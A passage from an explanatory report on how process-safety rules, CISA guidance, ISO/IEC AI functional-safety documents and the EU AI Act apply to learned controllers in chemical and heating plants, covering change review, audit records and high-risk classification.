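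The rule doesn't mention learned controllers, but it would be risky to argue that a retrained policy with the same inputs and outputs is a replacement in kind. If the specification requires only that the level stay between 0.5 and 1.5 m, two policies could both meet it in normal operation and behave very differently during start-up. An appendix to the rule lists "computer program revisions" and changes to alarms and interlocks as changes that need review. The appendix isn't mandatory, but a plant would have trouble justifying a decision to ignore it.

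For the column, four common changes might need the following work:

| Change | Example | What to do before using it |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Same reward, improved simulator | Repeat all tests; compare the old and new valve positions in the same situations |
| New reward | Double the penalty for valve movement | Repeat all tests; reopen the "more level" row, since the valve may now respond later |
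| Changed sensor | New inflow meter averages over 30 seconds instead of 5 | Test the policy with the slower signal, and with the meter frozen or reading zero |
| Widened limit | Raise the alarm from 1.5 to 2 m | Recalculate the operator's time, now 7.5 minutes instead of 15; update the procedures and train operators |

If a change alters the plant's written safety information, which includes the safe upper and lower limits for the process, the plant must update that information. A modification significant enough to require this update also requires a safety review before start-up. Moving the level setpoint from 1 to 1.2 m within approved limits would require neither. The appendix says operators must have some freedom within the established limits, and it seems reasonable to give a controller the same freedom.

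Controllers that keep learning are harder to fit into this procedure. The algae controller retuned daily on the real process would generate 365 changes a year. A plant could perhaps approve ranges for PID gains in advance and treat any retuning within them as already reviewed, provided it had also tested combinations of gains. This would not work for a neural policy with thousands of weights, because knowing the range of each weight would not help predict how the valve will move. Readable controllers therefore have a practical advantage that has little to do with operators' trust.

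Trials need review as well. According to the appendix, plants should set a time limit for temporary changes, which have caused a number of catastrophes. A 35-day test of direct control, like the first run at ENEOS, would therefore need an end date and a tested way back to the old controller. Advisory mode might also count as a change if the plant rewrites its procedures to have operators consult the controller's recommendations.

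### What an auditor would need

Plants covered by the US rule must audit their compliance at least every three years and update their hazard analysis at least every five. If a plant retrains its policy every month, there could be 36 versions between audits and 60 between updates. The rule doesn't specify records for learned controllers, but an auditor of the column would need at least these:

| Record | Example | What the auditor can check with it |
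|---|---|---|
| Training range | Inflow 20 to 40 m³/h, level 0.5 to 2 m | Whether the column has run outside that range |
| Reward | The full formula, with weights and units | Whether energy savings have gained weight relative to the level limit |
| Limits | Valve moves by at most 10 points a minute | Whether the software uses the approved limits |
| Tests | Every case and result, including failures, with the simulator version | Whether the tests cover each hazard that involves the policy |
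| Versions | A digital fingerprint of the policy file, with dates and approver | Which policy was running at a given moment |
| Overrides | Time, reason, and whether an operator, fallback or interlock intervened | How often something other than the policy set the valve |

The plant should also log the controller's inputs and outputs, so that engineers can replay a decision and explain it again if the original explanation tool proves unreliable. For a policy with memory, such as the compressor controller, engineers need the policy's internal state or the readings leading up to the decision as well. Stored explanations are less useful than these logs, and an attribution can't be checked without its baseline and the software version.

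These records matter most after an accident or near miss that could have caused a catastrophic release. The employer must then begin an investigation within 48 hours and report the contributing factors. If the plant has already overwritten the policy, investigators may never find out whether it would have closed the valve without the faulty reading.

The rule obliges employers to give the necessary information to the people who carry out hazard analyses, incident investigations and audits, even if it is a trade secret, though employers can require a confidentiality agreement. Because this duty falls on the employer and not the supplier, a plant that buys a learned controller should put access to the reward, training range and test results in the contract. Otherwise, it may be unable to get them when it needs them.

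### AI guidance and standards in December 2026

The process-safety rules above apply to a learned controller because it is part of a plant. Several newer texts deal with AI itself. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with partners from six other countries and published it on 3 December 2025. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, in January 2024, and they are developing a technical specification, TS 22440, under the same title. The European Union's AI Act has been law since August 2024, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed its definitions and dates in July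 2026.

| Text | Does it bind a plant? | Does it cover an ordinary learned controller? | Explanation, testing or independent protection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA guidance | No | Yes, in critical infrastructure | Recommends testing and a fallback, and explanation where possible |
| TR 5469 | No | Yes | Describes methods, including conventional safety functions around AI |
| TS 22440 | No, still in development | Yes, as drafted | Has a part for requirements |
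| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Yes, but not until December 2027 or August 2028 | Usually not | Require testing and output that people can interpret, but no separate interlock |

The CISA guidance explicitly includes reinforcement learning and is the most practical of these texts. It recommends testing first on equipment built for testing, then on realistic non-production systems that include actual hardware, and only then in the plant. It advises owners to set thresholds at which a process returns to non-AI control, and to log the AI's actions under an identity separate from those of people and other machines. It also advises them to consider first whether an established technology would be adequate. For the column, this would mean trying a well-tuned PID loop or MPC before training a policy.

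CISA's guidance is more cautious about explanation. It encourages owners to explore interpretable models and explanation tools where possible, but calls it "an open question" whether these techniques are adequate for operational technology. The evidence from the compressors and the four tanks also leaves this question open.

The guidance is less clear about direct control. It advises owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. A strict reading would rule out much of what the ENEOS controller does, since operators supervise it but don't approve each valve movement. A looser reading would allow direct control within tested limits, with an operator able to take over. The detailed examples don't show which reading is intended, because they concern predictive maintenance, in which the AI only recommends when to service a machine.

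TR 5469 covers using AI inside a safety function, using conventional safety functions to protect equipment that AI controls, and using AI to design safety functions. The column falls in the second category because a neural policy controls the outlet valve and a conventional interlock protects the feed. This arrangement is much easier to justify than putting the policy inside the interlock, where engineers would have to show that it fails in no more than one case in a hundred, including cases unlike those it was trained on. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it describes methods but doesn't set requirements.

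TS 22440 is meant to go further. BSI, the British standards body, describes the same scope, with specific attention to machine learning. ISO/IEC registered the requirements part as a project in May 2024 and closed comments on a committee draft of the examples part on 11 April 2026. A committee draft can still change considerably, so a plant could use it to prepare but shouldn't cite it as proof of compliance. Even after publication, the specification would be voluntary unless a contract or regulator required it.

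### When the EU AI Act would apply

The AI Act puts most of its technical duties on "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it serves as a safety component in certain critical infrastructure, which the law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists as critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Chemical production is not on the list, so a learned controller on a butadiene column would not be high-risk by this route. A controller for a town's heating supply might be, if it counts as a safety component.

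Since the July 2026 amendment, a component has counted as a safety component if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. In the accompanying explanation, European Union legislators state that systems intended solely for performance optimisation, automation or similar purposes do not have a safety function. An energy-saving controller for a heating network would therefore fall outside the first part of the definition.

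It could still fall within the second part if its failure could burst a pipe or scald someone. The law firm Cooley reads the new definition this way, saying that an optimising system escapes the high-risk duties only if its failure poses no risk to health or safety. Draft guidelines that the European Commission issued in May 2026 seem narrower. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, they cover a system in critical infrastructure only if it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity, and they exclude functions aimed at optimisation. But the draft predates the amendment, so it can't settle how to read the new wording.

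Independent protection makes it harder to decide whether a controller is high-risk. A process engineer would consider a controller failure dangerous without a working interlock but only a nuisance with one. Neither the new definition nor its explanation mentions such protection, so a heating company that wanted to rely on its interlocks to stay outside the high-risk category would need legal advice as well as a layer of protection analysis (LOPA).

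A controller can also count as high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product that needs an outside conformity assessment. Pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres are still among those products. For machinery, the amendment moved the detailed requirements to the EU's machinery regulation, which the Commission must update so that equivalent AI requirements apply by 2 August 2028. A policy that a plant trains for its own outlet valve would probably not count as high-risk on this basis, but an AI-based pressure cut-out that a supplier sells with a boiler might.

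The provider of a high-risk controller must make it transparent enough for users to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must describe its capabilities, limits and known risks. The people who oversee it must be able to understand those limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it. The Act also requires testing, automatic logs, and suitable levels of accuracy and robustness. It does not require attributions or any other particular kind of explanation, and it sets no test of faithfulness. A provider might satisfy the transparency duty with a clear manual and a good display, even if nobody could say exactly why the policy set a valve to 43%.

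The amendment postponed these duties for critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, mainly because the technical standards were late. For safety components in regulated products, it moved the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Companies that use an ordinary learned controller already have a weaker duty to take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who work with it, though the law doesn't require any particular level of knowledge. For the column, these measures could reasonably include showing operators what the policy does outside its training range and how to switch it off.

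High-risk controllers already in service before the relevant date are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. For a private operator's heating controller installed in early 2027, the exemption would therefore depend on whether later retraining counted as a significant change. Retraining with the same reward and slightly better data might not count, but introducing a new reward that lets the controller run closer to a pressure limit seems much more likely to. Records of versions, rewards and tests would help the company show what had changed.
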